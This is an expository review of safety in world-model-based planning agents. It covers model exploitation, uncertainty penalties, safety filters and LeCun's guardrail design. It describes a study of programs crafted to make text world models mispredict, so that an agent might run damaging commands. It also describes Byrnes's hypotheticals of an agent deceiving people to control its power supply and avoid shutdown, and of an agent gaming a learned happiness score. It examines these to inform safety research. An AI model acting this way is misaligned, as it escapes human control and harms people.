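Omitting the rule from the world model lowers the win rate by 0.091 if the omission goes unnoticed. A random game has a 0.025 chance of triggering the rule, so the chance that none of N independent random test games triggers it is 0.975^N. With 20 games, this is 0.60, so the expected loss in win rate is 0.091 × 0.60 = 0.055.

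| Random games in the test | Chance that the test misses the rule | Expected loss in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 0.055 |
| 40 | 36% | 0.033 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.007 |

(Aguilar Martín's own table uses a rounded cost of 0.12, which makes his figures about a third higher.)

A hundred games are therefore nearly enough for this rule, but far too few for a much rarer one. If the rule applied in one random game in a thousand and missing it hurt play just as much, a 100-game test would miss it 90% of the time, and the expected loss would be 0.082. It would take about 3,000 games to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

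The second factor in the formula is exact if the games are independent, but the first was measured for only one rule, one small game and one planner. The danger requires a rule that good players often trigger and random players seldom do. A rule that rarely matters to competent players would do little harm, however often the tests missed it. Aguilar Martín found no such gap in several small games with complete rules. For tic-tac-toe, he checked a generated program against all 5,478 reachable positions and found no errors that could affect a planner.

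More tests can show that a rule is missing but don't necessarily lead a model to add it. In 120 further attempts, two GPT-5 models received the incomplete rules and recordings of up to 200 games. With 200 games, the missing rule almost certainly appeared in the recordings, but every program still omitted it. Even 54 examples chosen to illustrate the rule didn't help. Adding artificial positions made the results worse, and one program's accuracy fell to 0.4% as the model tried to fit them. When Aguilar Martín stated the rule in the description, the model coded it correctly on the first attempt.

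He concludes that these models translate rules into code but don't infer them from examples, and he calls it a conjecture that this holds for all models. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count against the conjecture, because those games have no written rules. But the model could choose its own experiments in the games, which may be easier than finding a rule in someone else's recordings.

Testing the program on the kind of games its planner will play is a more efficient remedy than running thousands of random games. Aguilar Martín demonstrated this with Beacon, a small hidden-information game he built. A faulty function for guessing the hidden state passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but the player that relied on it lost every game. When he replaced one of the random games with a game by a competent player, the test exposed the fault. This method requires a competent player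 who already has the true rules, so it works for a game but may not work for a new situation.

### Situations without an original to test against

Lehrach and Aguilar Martín could both compare a generated program with a working original, but developers who need a world model for a new situation often don't have an original. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, propose tests that don't require one. Some check general properties, such as whether the same action in the same state always gives the same result. Others compare the program with about five short playthroughs that a leading language model writes from the rules. The property checks can't detect a rule that is consistent but wrong, and the comparisons will miss a mistake in the program if the language model made the same mistake in the playthroughs.

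Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, show that a program can run and still be far from the intended one. Five language models each wrote formal models of nine simple games, three times per game. Of the 135 formal models, 134 passed a strict check that they ran and were internally consistent. Only 28 had the same structure as the researchers' reference model, even though the comparison ignored differences in naming and looked no more than three steps ahead. Of the 45 combinations of language model and game, only four matched the reference in all three runs.

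Most errors in the games were additions. In one game, Claude Opus 5 invented bids that the description explicitly ruled out and expanded a compact model to 101 states. In open-ended situations, such as sharing scarce resources, four of the five models tended to leave things out instead. All 135 results from the games passed automated checks for the expected content, which didn't catch the additions.

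A model can differ from the reference and still be reasonable, because the same situation can be described in several ways. For example, a model that splits one state into two may lead to the same decisions. The older Llama 3.3 matched the reference most often, nine times out of 27, while Claude Opus 5 matched it once. This suggests the measure partly rewards simple models rather than accurate ones. Djaffal and colleagues also switched off the language models' extended reasoning, which may have lowered the scores.

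The differences are still large enough to affect a planner. Across 11 open-ended situations, 10 of Claude Opus 5's models included chance events, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Someone planning with GPT-5.6 Sol's models would usually be treating the outcome of every action as certain. In another set of cases, naming the country in the description, with nothing else changed, lowered agreement with the reference for four of the five language models. Djaffal and colleagues have not yet asked people to judge which of these differences are justified.

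## How planning turns model errors into unsafe actions

A planner compares many plans and carries out the one with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to choose plans that the world model overrates. This tendency, called *model exploitation*, can turn a mistake that is rare in ordinary tests, such as the missing rule in Aguilar Martín's chess program, into one that affects a large share of decisions.

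### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose a robot compares plans for moving a cup, and every plan has a true value of 0. The model's prediction for each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The predictions are right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest one. The highest prediction averages about 2.5 among 100 plans and about 3.2 among 1,000. The robot gets 0 either way, so searching more plans only increases the overestimate.

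Real plans differ in value, so search also finds better ones. If the true values and the prediction errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 100 plans has a predicted value of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8. Half of its apparent advantage is error, but the robot still does better than if it picked a plan at random.

Search becomes harmful when a few of the errors are very large. Suppose one plan in a thousand smashes the cup, and the model predicts a value of +10 for that plan when its true value is −5. A planner that compares ten plans will rarely find such a plan, but one that compares 1,000 has a 63% chance of finding at least one, which it will then choose.

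| Plans compared | Predicted value of the best, if all are worth 0 | True value of the choice, if plans differ | True value, if one plan in 1,000 is a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | −2.3 |

Exploitation comes from choosing among predictions, and it can happen even when each plan is only one step long. It differs from compounding error, which builds up along a single rollout even if nobody chose that rollout for its outcome. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) tested trained models on 10,000 single steps per environment, all from the training data. In several settings, the models often predicted the recorded outcome more accurately when given a slightly different action than when given the action that produced it.

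The two problems also make each other worse. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how searching for good actions leads the model into situations that were rare in its training data. Small errors in those situations then accumulate as the rollout continues.

### How accurate a model has to be

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The paper proves that if an agent can adjust its action probabilities freely, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or scores them all the same. This remains true if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies.

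Many of these reversals are too small to matter. The paper therefore derives a *safe horizon*, the furthest an agent can plan with a guarantee that no reversal is larger than ε:

H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and H is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on later rewards. δ is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states after any action. If we tolerate reversals worth up to one step's full reward (ε = 1), a model with δ = 1% is safe for 11 steps. A model with δ = 0.01% is safe for 101 steps, so planning about ten times as far requires δ to be 100 times smaller. Dreamer's γ of 0.997 corresponds to 333 steps and would require a δ of about 0.0009%.

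This is a worst-case guarantee for environments with a finite number of states. A planner can look beyond the safe horizon without a serious reversal, so experiments are needed to measure how often exploitation occurs in practice.

### When longer search makes plans worse

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measures how planning exploits model errors when the goal is given as an image, as it is with V-JEPA 2-AC. In a simulated task called Wall, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. The planner samples 300 action sequences and keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted distance to the goal. It then samples 300 more around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. After every round, the researchers executed the current plan from the starting point.

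The plan succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds, but only 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that the plan from at least one round had solved.

Tian and colleagues traced the failures to a fault in the training data, where the recorded positions moved only half as far as the agent did in the images. The model therefore underestimated how far an action would carry the agent, and the planner chose actions that were too large. Standard checks did not reveal this, because the model's error on held-out data looked normal. The predicted distance barely separated failing plans from successful ones, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is to be expected, because the planner had already minimized that distance.

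*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) argues that any kind of search can cause this problem if it concentrates on cases where the model's errors are favourable. The severity varied widely across the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, but in the other six it failed on at most 8%.

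*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) also found less exploitation than one might fear. All of its planners overestimated their returns by about 2, which the paper attributes to how it estimates long-term value. A planner that combined sampling with the model's gradients, which show directly how to improve a plan, overestimated its returns no more than one that used sampling alone.

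Replanning can hide the problem. On the simulated Wall task, the standard planner succeeded 88% of the time when it stopped each search after ten rounds and could make a second plan. A second plan is enough when an agent has walked into a simulated wall, but not when a robot has already dropped a cup.

### From a hidden obstacle to a collision

Model exploitation is only one step in the path from an error to an accident. Wang and colleagues divide that path into six stages and illustrate it with a hypothetical robot that approaches an obstacle it can't see. With some details added, the failure could go like this:

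1. *Data and observations.* The robot's camera sees a box on the floor, and then a trolley blocks the view.
2. *State and memory.* The latent state loses the box's location.
3. *Dynamics and imagination.* The model predicts a clear path, which would be correct if the box were not there.
4. *Evaluation and planning.* The path through the box is the shortest, so the planner ranks it first.
5. *Action and control.* The box comes back into view, but the brakes respond half a second late. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels another 75 centimetres before it starts to slow down.
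6. *Feedback and update.* A separate emergency brake may still prevent the collision. If the log then pairs the planned action, driving on, with the outcome, no collision, the next round of training will teach the model that the path was safe.

Wang and colleagues assign a failure to the earliest stage at which safety-relevant information becomes wrong. In this example, the error began in the state, so a better dynamics model would not have prevented the accident. The failures on Wall began in the data, and the planner then spread the error by selecting plans that looked better because of it. If a model correctly predicts a risk and the planner does not take it into account, the fault lies in planning.

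Measured errors at the third stage can be biased towards predicting success. In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) tested how well Qwen-AgentWorld could predict how short computer programs would end. It gave the correct exit code, the number that signals success or failure, for 97% of the 612 programs that finished normally, 49% of the 75 that ran out of time or memory, and 31% of the 13 that ended in an error. The last group is small, but an agent that uses a world model to check whether a command is safe to run most needs correct predictions about failures.

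At the feedback stage, Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a world model detected unexpected forces on a real quadcopter by comparing its predictions with what happened. The experiment showed that the system could notice a problem, but not that it could recover in time. Few studies trace an error from a prediction to its consequences. Reports of robot crashes usually lack the records needed to tell whether the robot's memory, dynamics model or brakes failed first.

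### Penalising uncertainty

One defence is to make the planner avoid plans whose outcomes the model cannot predict reliably. Engineers often train an *ensemble*, several models with the same task but different random starting points or training samples. Where the data are plentiful, the models should agree. Where they disagree, the planner subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

adjusted reward = r − λu

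Here u measures the disagreement and λ sets how cautious the planner is. Suppose five models predict that a quick swing of the cup is worth 9, 1, 8, −4 and 6. The average is 4 and the standard deviation is 4.9. For a slow lift they predict 3, 3, 4, 2 and 3, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Without a penalty, the planner chooses the swing. With λ = 0.5, the penalized values are about 1.6 for the swing and 2.7 for the lift, so the planner chooses the lift.

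The penalty weight λ can determine whether a robot works. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trained a walking policy from recorded data of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards inside the model but failed badly outside it. With a stronger penalty, the results inside and outside the model agreed.

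*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) repeated this kind of training and found that a larger λ narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated returns but also lowered the imagined reward. A very cautious robot may avoid useful actions and never gather the experience that would reduce its model's uncertainty. An ensemble of five models also takes roughly five times as much computation to train and query as a single model.

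A more basic weakness is that the models in an ensemble can all make the same error, for instance because they learned from the same faulty data. Wang and colleagues also point out that uncertainty estimates can be accurate on average but not for the plans a planner selects. A planner that picks the plan with the highest adjusted reward will favour plans whose uncertainty the ensemble underestimates. The penalty therefore reduces exploitation of model errors, but the planner can also exploit errors in the uncertainty estimates.

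### Restraining the search

Tian and colleagues compared an ensemble penalty with several other remedies on Wall:

| Change | Success of the final plan | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| None (30 rounds) | 39% | – |
| Three times as many candidates | 45% | Three times the search |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 52% | Lower success on two other tasks |
| Stop the search early | 56% | Trial problems to find the right stopping point |
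| Penalise disagreement among five models | 61% | Four more models |
| Round-trip check | 76% | A small extra network and up to 3.1% more planning time |
| Correct the data and retrain | 82% | Someone has to find the fault |

The *round-trip check*, their own method, trains a small network to estimate the total movement commanded between two consecutive states. During planning, the network makes this estimate for the predicted states, and the check penalizes any plan that commands larger movements than those states support. With another world model and planner on the same task, the check raised success from 56% to 94%.

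The check can lower the success rate where there is little exploitation to correct. In two of the six combinations that already worked well, success fell from 100% to 92% and from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend first running the planner on about 50 problems and executing its plan after every round, to see whether later rounds lose solutions that earlier rounds found. This test requires a simulator or a place where failed plans do no damage.

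Other researchers limit which plans the model evaluates. *Back on Track* (2026) searches only near the actions that an existing policy would take, and reports that this reduces exploitation without eliminating it. *CriticJEPA* (2026) uses a separate component to propose plans and uses the world model mainly to choose between them. This improved control without changing the learned dynamics. But the planner can no longer find good plans that are very different from those its policy or proposal component suggests.

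One can also improve the model where planning is most likely to expose its errors. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* does this by planning with the model, correcting the predicted trajectories and training on the results. This corrects errors that planning has already exposed, but it requires a source of true outcomes.

### Limits on predicted harm

An uncertainty penalty discourages unreliable predictions, but it doesn't tell the planner which outcomes are dangerous. For this, engineers can define a separate *safety cost*, such as 1 for each spill, and set a budget d:

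maximise expected reward, subject to expected safety cost ≤ d

*SafeDreamer* (2023) builds such a constraint into Dreamer's method. Alongside the critic that estimates future reward, it trains a second critic that estimates future safety cost. The policy practises in latent rollouts and in effect maximises

expected reward − μ × (expected safety cost − d)

The system raises the multiplier μ when the cost exceeds the budget and lowers it when the cost is below the budget, so the designer doesn't have to guess in advance how much reward a spill should outweigh.

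The constraint usually reduces reward because it rules out fast but risky plans. It also limits only the average harm. Suppose a small spill counts as 1 unit of harm and scalding someone counts as 100. A plan that always spills a little has an expected harm of 1, and so does a plan that scalds someone once in a hundred attempts. A limit of 1 permits both. An engineer could instead limit the probability of scalding to 0.1%, but the model would have to estimate very small probabilities correctly.

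Planners can exploit errors in predicted costs just as they exploit errors in predicted rewards. Suppose every plan truly has a safety cost of 2, the budget is 1, and the predictions have an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each plan has only a 2.3% chance of appearing to meet the budget. But among 100 plans with independent errors, there is a 90% chance that at least one will appear acceptable, and the planner will use it although no plan is safe. (A cost that leaves out a type of harm is a different problem, because the goal itself is then wrong.)

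### Fallback controllers

A fallback controller takes over when an action looks dangerous, whether a human or a program proposed it. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) tested one on a robot arm holding an open bag of Skittles. When a human operator began to pull up the closed end of the bag too quickly, the estimated safety fell below a threshold and the fallback controller overrode the operator. This prevented the sharp pull that had spilled the Skittles in a run without the controller.

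Such a filter can fail in unfamiliar situations because it relies on the world model's predictions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) therefore treats high model uncertainty as a danger in itself. It uses recorded cases to set the threshold for high uncertainty, and tests the filter in simulation and on hardware, including a robot playing Jenga under a person's control. *When World Models Lie* (2026) instead compares each prediction with what the robot then observes, and makes the filter more cautious when recent errors have been large. This works best if errors grow gradually, because the filter can't react to an error before measuring it.

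Frequent false alarms are the most obvious drawback of a safety filter. If a filter checks ten actions per second and wrongly rejects 1% of them, it will interrupt the robot about once every ten seconds. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that if the encoder has dropped the detail that separates a safe situation from an unsafe one, the filter must make the same decision in both. It can either block the action in both, which causes a false alarm in the safe situation, or allow it in both, which lets the robot act in the unsafe one.

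The fallback also has to start while recovery is still possible. In the hidden-obstacle example, even a perfectly accurate alarm would be useless if it sounded only when the robot was ten centimetres from the box.

### Deliberate manipulation

An attacker can deliberately search for the model errors that a planner would otherwise find by accident. Imgrund and colleagues studied agents that would use a text world model to check commands before running them on a real computer. They tested Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model on 700 short programs designed to cause mispredictions, and in the worst category the predictions were wrong up to 95% of the time.

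That figure counts any difference between the predicted and real output, including harmless ones. In the same category, Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the exit code correctly 87% of the time. The experiment tested the world models on their own, so it doesn't show that 95% of attacks on a complete agent would succeed. Imgrund and colleagues published no complete attacks and knew of no publicly available agent system that relied on such a model.

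A wrong prediction could still cause serious harm by leading an agent to run a damaging command, make a system unavailable or run up large bills for its operator. A world model that keeps a record of everything the agent has done could also leak private information from that record.

Imgrund and colleagues expect better training to fix some of these weaknesses, but they argue that others are intrinsic to approximate world models. A model cannot reliably predict events that depend on chance or on facts it was never given about a computer. Making the model larger would not remove these limits, although giving it more information about the real system would help with some. The researchers recommend treating both the agent and its world model as untrusted, and limiting the time, memory and money that either can use.

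Wang and colleagues describe related attacks on world models for robots and vehicles, many of them tested only in simulation or on recorded data. They found no demonstration of an attack in which a manipulated action affects the data used for the next update and, through that update, later behaviour.

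## Whether explicit objectives make a planning agent easier to align

Uncertainty penalties and fallback controllers protect people from an agent's wrong predictions, but an agent that predicts perfectly can still do harm if it has the wrong goal. Yann LeCun claims that his design, which he calls *objective-driven AI*, deals with this problem too. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control* reports his proposal to build AI that can act only to achieve the goals people set for it, within limits he calls *guardrails*.

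### How costs steer the agent

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, describes an agent made of separate modules. A perception module estimates the present state, and a world model predicts the states that would follow each imagined sequence of actions. A cost module scores those states, and an actor searches for the sequence with the lowest total. This is model-predictive control, with costs in place of rewards:

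total cost = task cost of the final state + guardrail costs of every state along the way

The task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal. The guardrail costs apply to every predicted state, so they would penalize a plan in which a robot spills water on the way to the shelf, even if the cup ends up in the right place.

The cost module has a fixed part, which training never changes, and a learned part. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason like animals and humans*, the fixed part, or *intrinsic cost*, measures immediate "discomfort", such as damage to the agent or a breach of a hard-coded rule. The learned part is a critic that predicts future intrinsic cost, so the agent can account for consequences beyond the end of a rollout.

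### When a request conflicts with a guardrail

One of LeCun's proposed guardrails, as The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity* reports, is that a robot should not swing its arm around when people are nearby, especially if it is holding a kitchen knife. Suppose someone asks a robot to put a knife away while another person stands next to the drawer. The costs might be:

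| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing the arm quickly past the person | 2 | 100 | 102 |
| Reach slowly around the person | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Leave the knife where it is | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The robot reaches around slowly. If something blocks that route, it leaves the knife where it is. Nobody has to train it to refuse this particular request, because the refusal follows from the costs.

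LeCun contrasts this design with language models. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he calls for systems that are safe "by design not by fine-tuning". A language model processes the user's request and the developer's rules in the same network, so unusual wording can sometimes get around the rules. In LeCun's design, the request sets the task cost and has no direct effect on the guardrails. This separation is an advantage, at least against attacks that work through wording alone.

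However, a guardrail that is one term in a sum can be outweighed by the other terms. If an urgent request multiplied every task cost by ten and the slow route were blocked, the fast swing would have a total cost of 120 and leaving the knife a total cost of 200, so the robot would swing. A designer could forbid any plan that breaks a guardrail, but almost any movement near a person carries some risk of contact, so the designer would still have to decide how much risk to allow. In LeCun's lecture, the agent can plan for either the average outcome or the worst one, but a robot that always planned for the worst might never pick up the knife.

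It is also unclear how fixed the guardrails are. LeCun's 2022 position paper says that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, but also that a *configurator*, the module that prepares the others for a task, may modulate it to produce different behaviour at different times. If the configurator is a trained network and can weaken a guardrail, the agent's safety depends on what that network has learned.

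### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on aligning agents of this general kind, accepts that the architecture might lead to safe AI but objects that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023), he collects everything specific in the position paper about this module and finds only brief suggestions, including costs for pain and hunger, a drive for curiosity, and "good" feelings when nearby people are happy.

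Byrnes's first argument concerns *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means. Suppose a low battery counts as hunger, and the agent's world model predicts that people might not recharge it. The agent will then favor plans in which it controls its own power supply, and some of those plans may involve deceiving people. Removing hunger, pain and curiosity from the agent's objectives would not solve the problem. The agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and even a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell gives it reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

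LeCun has argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. That doesn't answer Byrnes, whose agent seeks control only to keep its battery charged. How serious the problem is depends more on what the agent can do and how far ahead it plans. A kitchen robot that looks two seconds ahead will not find a plan to take over its power supply, but a human-level assistant of the kind LeCun wants to build might if it can plan months ahead.

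The second argument concerns the costs that are supposed to make the agent kind. Since LeCun's paper doesn't explain how to build them, Byrnes proposes a method himself:

1. People watch video recorded by the robot and answer five questions about each frame on a scale of 1 to 10. The questions ask, for example, whether nearby humans are experiencing joy and whether a human is in pain.
2. The engineers combine the answers into one score, in which pain counts against the robot.
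3. A neural network learns to predict this score for any frame.
4. The engineers freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost.

Byrnes then imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips. The people are delirious and constantly thank the AI, so it gets top marks for company, interaction, joy, praise and the absence of pain. He admits that the agent might not want to follow this particular plan, but he thinks some failure of this kind is fairly likely and sees no strong reason to expect the design to prevent it.

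Two trained networks have to generalise correctly. The frozen network must score situations that its human labellers never saw, and the critic must estimate the cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. In both cases, the agent's search makes errors more likely to matter. An agent that edits videos of happy people might find a texture that scores extremely high and prefer it to the people. A planner can also exploit the critic's errors, so the critic can misdirect the agent even if the fixed cost is correct.

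An obvious fix is to penalise plans that differ too much from past experience. Byrnes thinks this has promise, but he expects simple versions to stop the agent from learning new things or doing research. That matters less for a warehouse robot than for an AI scientist.

*Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a LessWrong post about LeCun's paper, raises the further possibility that the trained modules could develop their own goals. Byrnes is less worried about this because he thinks a world model in this kind of system is unlikely to contain a hidden planning agent. His main concern is the ordinary failure in which every module does its job and the resulting plan is harmful.

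### A guardrail that reads the wrong variable

A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that the intrinsic cost would probably read the world model's latent variables rather than raw camera images. Byrnes agreed that this might make the first generalisation problem less severe, but did not expect it to disappear, for the reason illustrated by the knife robot example.

A robot's engineers want a guardrail for when a person is nearby. They record 1,000 scenes with a person close to the robot and find a latent variable, z, that is above 0.5 in 990 of them. They then add 100 to the cost of any fast swing while z is above 0.5. But z tracks upright bodies that the camera can see, and in the other ten scenes the person was kneeling.

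| Situation | Value of z | Cost of fast swing | Cost of slow reach | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is nearby | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | Fast swing |
| A person is standing nearby | 0.9 | 102 | 5 | Slow reach |
| A person is kneeling nearby | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | Fast swing |
| A person is standing, but the robot first pushes a trolley in front of them | 0.1 | 3 | 5 | Fast swing |

The world model can be perfectly accurate in all four situations. When the person is kneeling, it may predict exactly where the knife will go and that the knife will cut them. Other latent variables may even encode the person's presence. The robot still chooses the fast swing because the guardrail depends only on z.

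The robot swings fast near a person only when the detector misses that person, so a detector that works in 99% of test scenes may be less safe than it sounds. The trolley case is worse because the robot's own action causes the miss. A cruder world model might not predict that the trolley would lower z, and the planner would then not favor that plan on those grounds. Improving the world model can therefore make a bad guardrail more dangerous.

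Every prediction here is true, whereas in model exploitation the planner benefits from a false one. More data on how arms and knives move would therefore not help. The engineers would have to change the guardrail, for example by including kneeling people in their recordings or adding a pressure sensor to the floor. They can correct each failure once they know about it, but Byrnes doubts this would work for a very capable agent, whose search would keep finding failures they had not thought of.

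A fixed guardrail can also become outdated if the world model keeps learning, as Byrnes noted in the same discussion. After further training, z might track something else, but the guardrail would still use it as before. A commenter suggested updating the most abstract parts of the world model very slowly, perhaps with little change over any five years, so that people and safety systems could keep up. Engineers could also freeze the encoder, as Assran and colleagues did when they turned V-JEPA 2 into a robot's world model. Either remedy makes the guardrail more stable but limits how much the agent can learn about new kinds of situations.

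### LeCun's later statements and AMI Labs

Since Byrnes's post, LeCun has mostly repeated the proposal with more examples. In August 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that people would not be able to keep superintelligent machines subservient forever. He proposed giving the machines something like a mother's instinct to care for her child. LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own idea. He named submission to humans and empathy as guardrails, along with many simple rules such as not running people over.

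The two proposals are less similar than LeCun suggests, because Hinton rejects the submission that LeCun wants to hardwire. Some guardrails on LeCun's list are also much harder to implement than others. Engineers can define "don't run people over" in terms of positions and speeds, although they still need a reliable way to detect people. Nobody has a comparable definition of empathy, and Byrnes aims his criticism mainly at goals of that kind.

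LeCun compares guardrails to the instincts that evolution gave animals. He points out that parental instincts also lead people and many animals to care for helpless creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. This side effect is pleasant, but it shows that a drive can extend well beyond its original target. A designer who hardwired a drive into a machine would need to know in advance what else it would lead the machine to do.

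AMI Labs, LeCun's company, says that its systems will be "controllable and safe" and will plan "subject to safety guardrails". It does not say in its statement who will write the guardrails or how anyone will test them. Both tasks may be easier in the company's first markets. It names industrial process control and healthcare among its intended applications, and The News International reports that LeCun wants to work with manufacturers and biomedical companies. In a chemical plant, an important guardrail might be a limit on a tank's temperature, which a thermometer can measure directly. Objective-driven AI is most convincing in settings like this, where people can state the danger as a measurable quantity. Success there would be little evidence that a general assistant could have a guardrail for empathy.

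*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), a reply to Byrnes, is more optimistic and suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might solve the problems Byrnes describes. It adds that the design is worth studying even if nobody builds it, because finding its flaws would be good practice for judging safety proposals written by AI.

LeCun and Byrnes also disagree about how urgent the problem is. Byrnes compares the project to engineering a new intelligent species and says researchers should halt all other work on it until they know how to make the species care about people. LeCun considers existing language models intrinsically unsafe, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*. But French Tech Journal also reports that he rejected a pause in AI development at an event at Sciences Po in Paris, warning that safety fears could entrench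 the dominant companies.

### Can people read the model and its plans?

Byrnes writes that if engineers could read the critic well enough, they could compare the agent's motives directly with their own intentions and would no longer need a perfect intrinsic cost. Separate modules help somewhat with this. Byrnes argues that even if the world model and the critic are each "a big mess of a trillion uninterpretable floating-point numbers", engineers know where each one is stored, what it does and how training updates it. A commenter objected that the modules' labels could mislead engineers, because a critic or an actor may also learn about the world, and a world model may absorb some of the agent's values.

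Anyone can use a separate world model to predict the result of an action, but the prediction may be a latent state, a list of several thousand numbers. Dreamer's decoder can turn this list into a picture. LeCun's joint-embedding models learn without reconstructing images, so engineers have to train a decoder or a *probe*, a small network that detects one property in the latent state, such as whether a person is nearby.

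The clearest interpretability results so far come from small networks in worlds that researchers already understand. Beckmann and colleagues, for example, could compare their taxi network's activations with a map of Manhattan. Researchers have no complete map of everything that matters to a robot working in a home. A probe detects only what its designers chose to look for, so one trained to detect people won't reveal that the robot has overlooked a gas leak.

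One commenter on Byrnes's post recalled a broader proposal to train separate networks that translate latent states into text. Engineers would then need to understand only the predicted states, not the much larger networks that produce them. But Byrnes pointed out that a latent state may also reflect which aspect of a scene the AI is attending to. If someone feels physically well but is very distressed, a translation or label could be correct about one aspect and miss the other. A translator trained on ordinary scenes may also fail on the unusual states that a planner's search produces.

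Inspecting a plan can be useful even if the latent state is hard to read. An objective-driven agent can record the cost of every plan it compared, so an engineer investigating an accident with the knife robot could see that the fast swing had a cost of 2 and the slow reach had a cost of 5. If a decoder showed a person kneeling by the drawer while z was at 0.1, the engineer would know that the prediction was correct and the guardrail had failed. A policy that maps camera images straight to motor commands leaves no such record.

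Long plans may be harder to follow. LeCun uses the example of a trip from New York University to Paris, in which a high-level model sets the goal of reaching the airport and lower-level models work out how to leave the building and find a taxi. Each level has its own guardrails. The plan is easy to understand in his lecture because he labelled the steps in English. In a trained system, each subgoal would be a latent state, which need not correspond to an idea as simple as "reach the airport".

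Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it without a decoder. But a model can write a plausible explanation that leaves out what determined its answer, and OpenAI reported that written reasoning had become a less reliable way to understand GPT-6 Astra. In LeCun's design, the predicted states determine the choice because the planner computes the costs from them. A reader can therefore be more confident that these states influenced the action, but may find them much harder to interpret.

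This advantage disappears in an agent such as Dreamer, whose trained actor no longer uses the world model's forecasts to choose actions. An engineer can still run the model beside the actor, but its forecasts may have nothing to do with why the actor chose an action. LeCun recommends planning over reinforcement learning, which he would use only to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan does not turn out as predicted. Yet his 2022 paper also describes a faster mode, in which a policy trained to imitate the planner's decisions acts directly on the perceived state. A robot in that mode may have learned to keep its knife away from people, but it does not calculate the guardrail cost of a movement before making it.

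## Checking actions against a model before they are taken

In LeCun's design, the planner that searches for an action also calculates the action's guardrail costs. Another approach puts a separate check between the AI and the world, and an action goes ahead only if it passes. The language model that vetoed purchases in WebShop was a check of this kind, but it could offer only a prediction. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want the check to supply a proof. Their proposal has three parts:

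- A *world model* describes what could happen as a result of each thing the AI does.
- A *safety specification* states in mathematical terms which outcomes are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can find failures but can't show that none are left. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. The researchers also compare AI to bridges, noting that about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A deeper theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

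### One decision, from proposal to approval

Suppose an AI that balances a power grid proposes to charge a large battery at 80 megawatts for ten minutes. The check might work like this:

1. The AI submits its proposal. The verifier doesn't need to know how the AI arrived at it, so the AI can be a neural network that nobody understands.
2. The world model gives the range of events that could follow, including a jump in demand or the loss of a power line.
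3. The specification says that the chance of the grid's frequency leaving its safe range must be at most one in a million.
4. The verifier looks for a proof that limits this chance. If it proves a limit of four in ten million, the battery starts charging. If the best limit it can prove is three in 100,000, the system refuses.
5. While the battery charges, a monitor compares the sensor readings with the world model's assumptions. If demand moves outside the assumed range, a simpler backup controller takes over.

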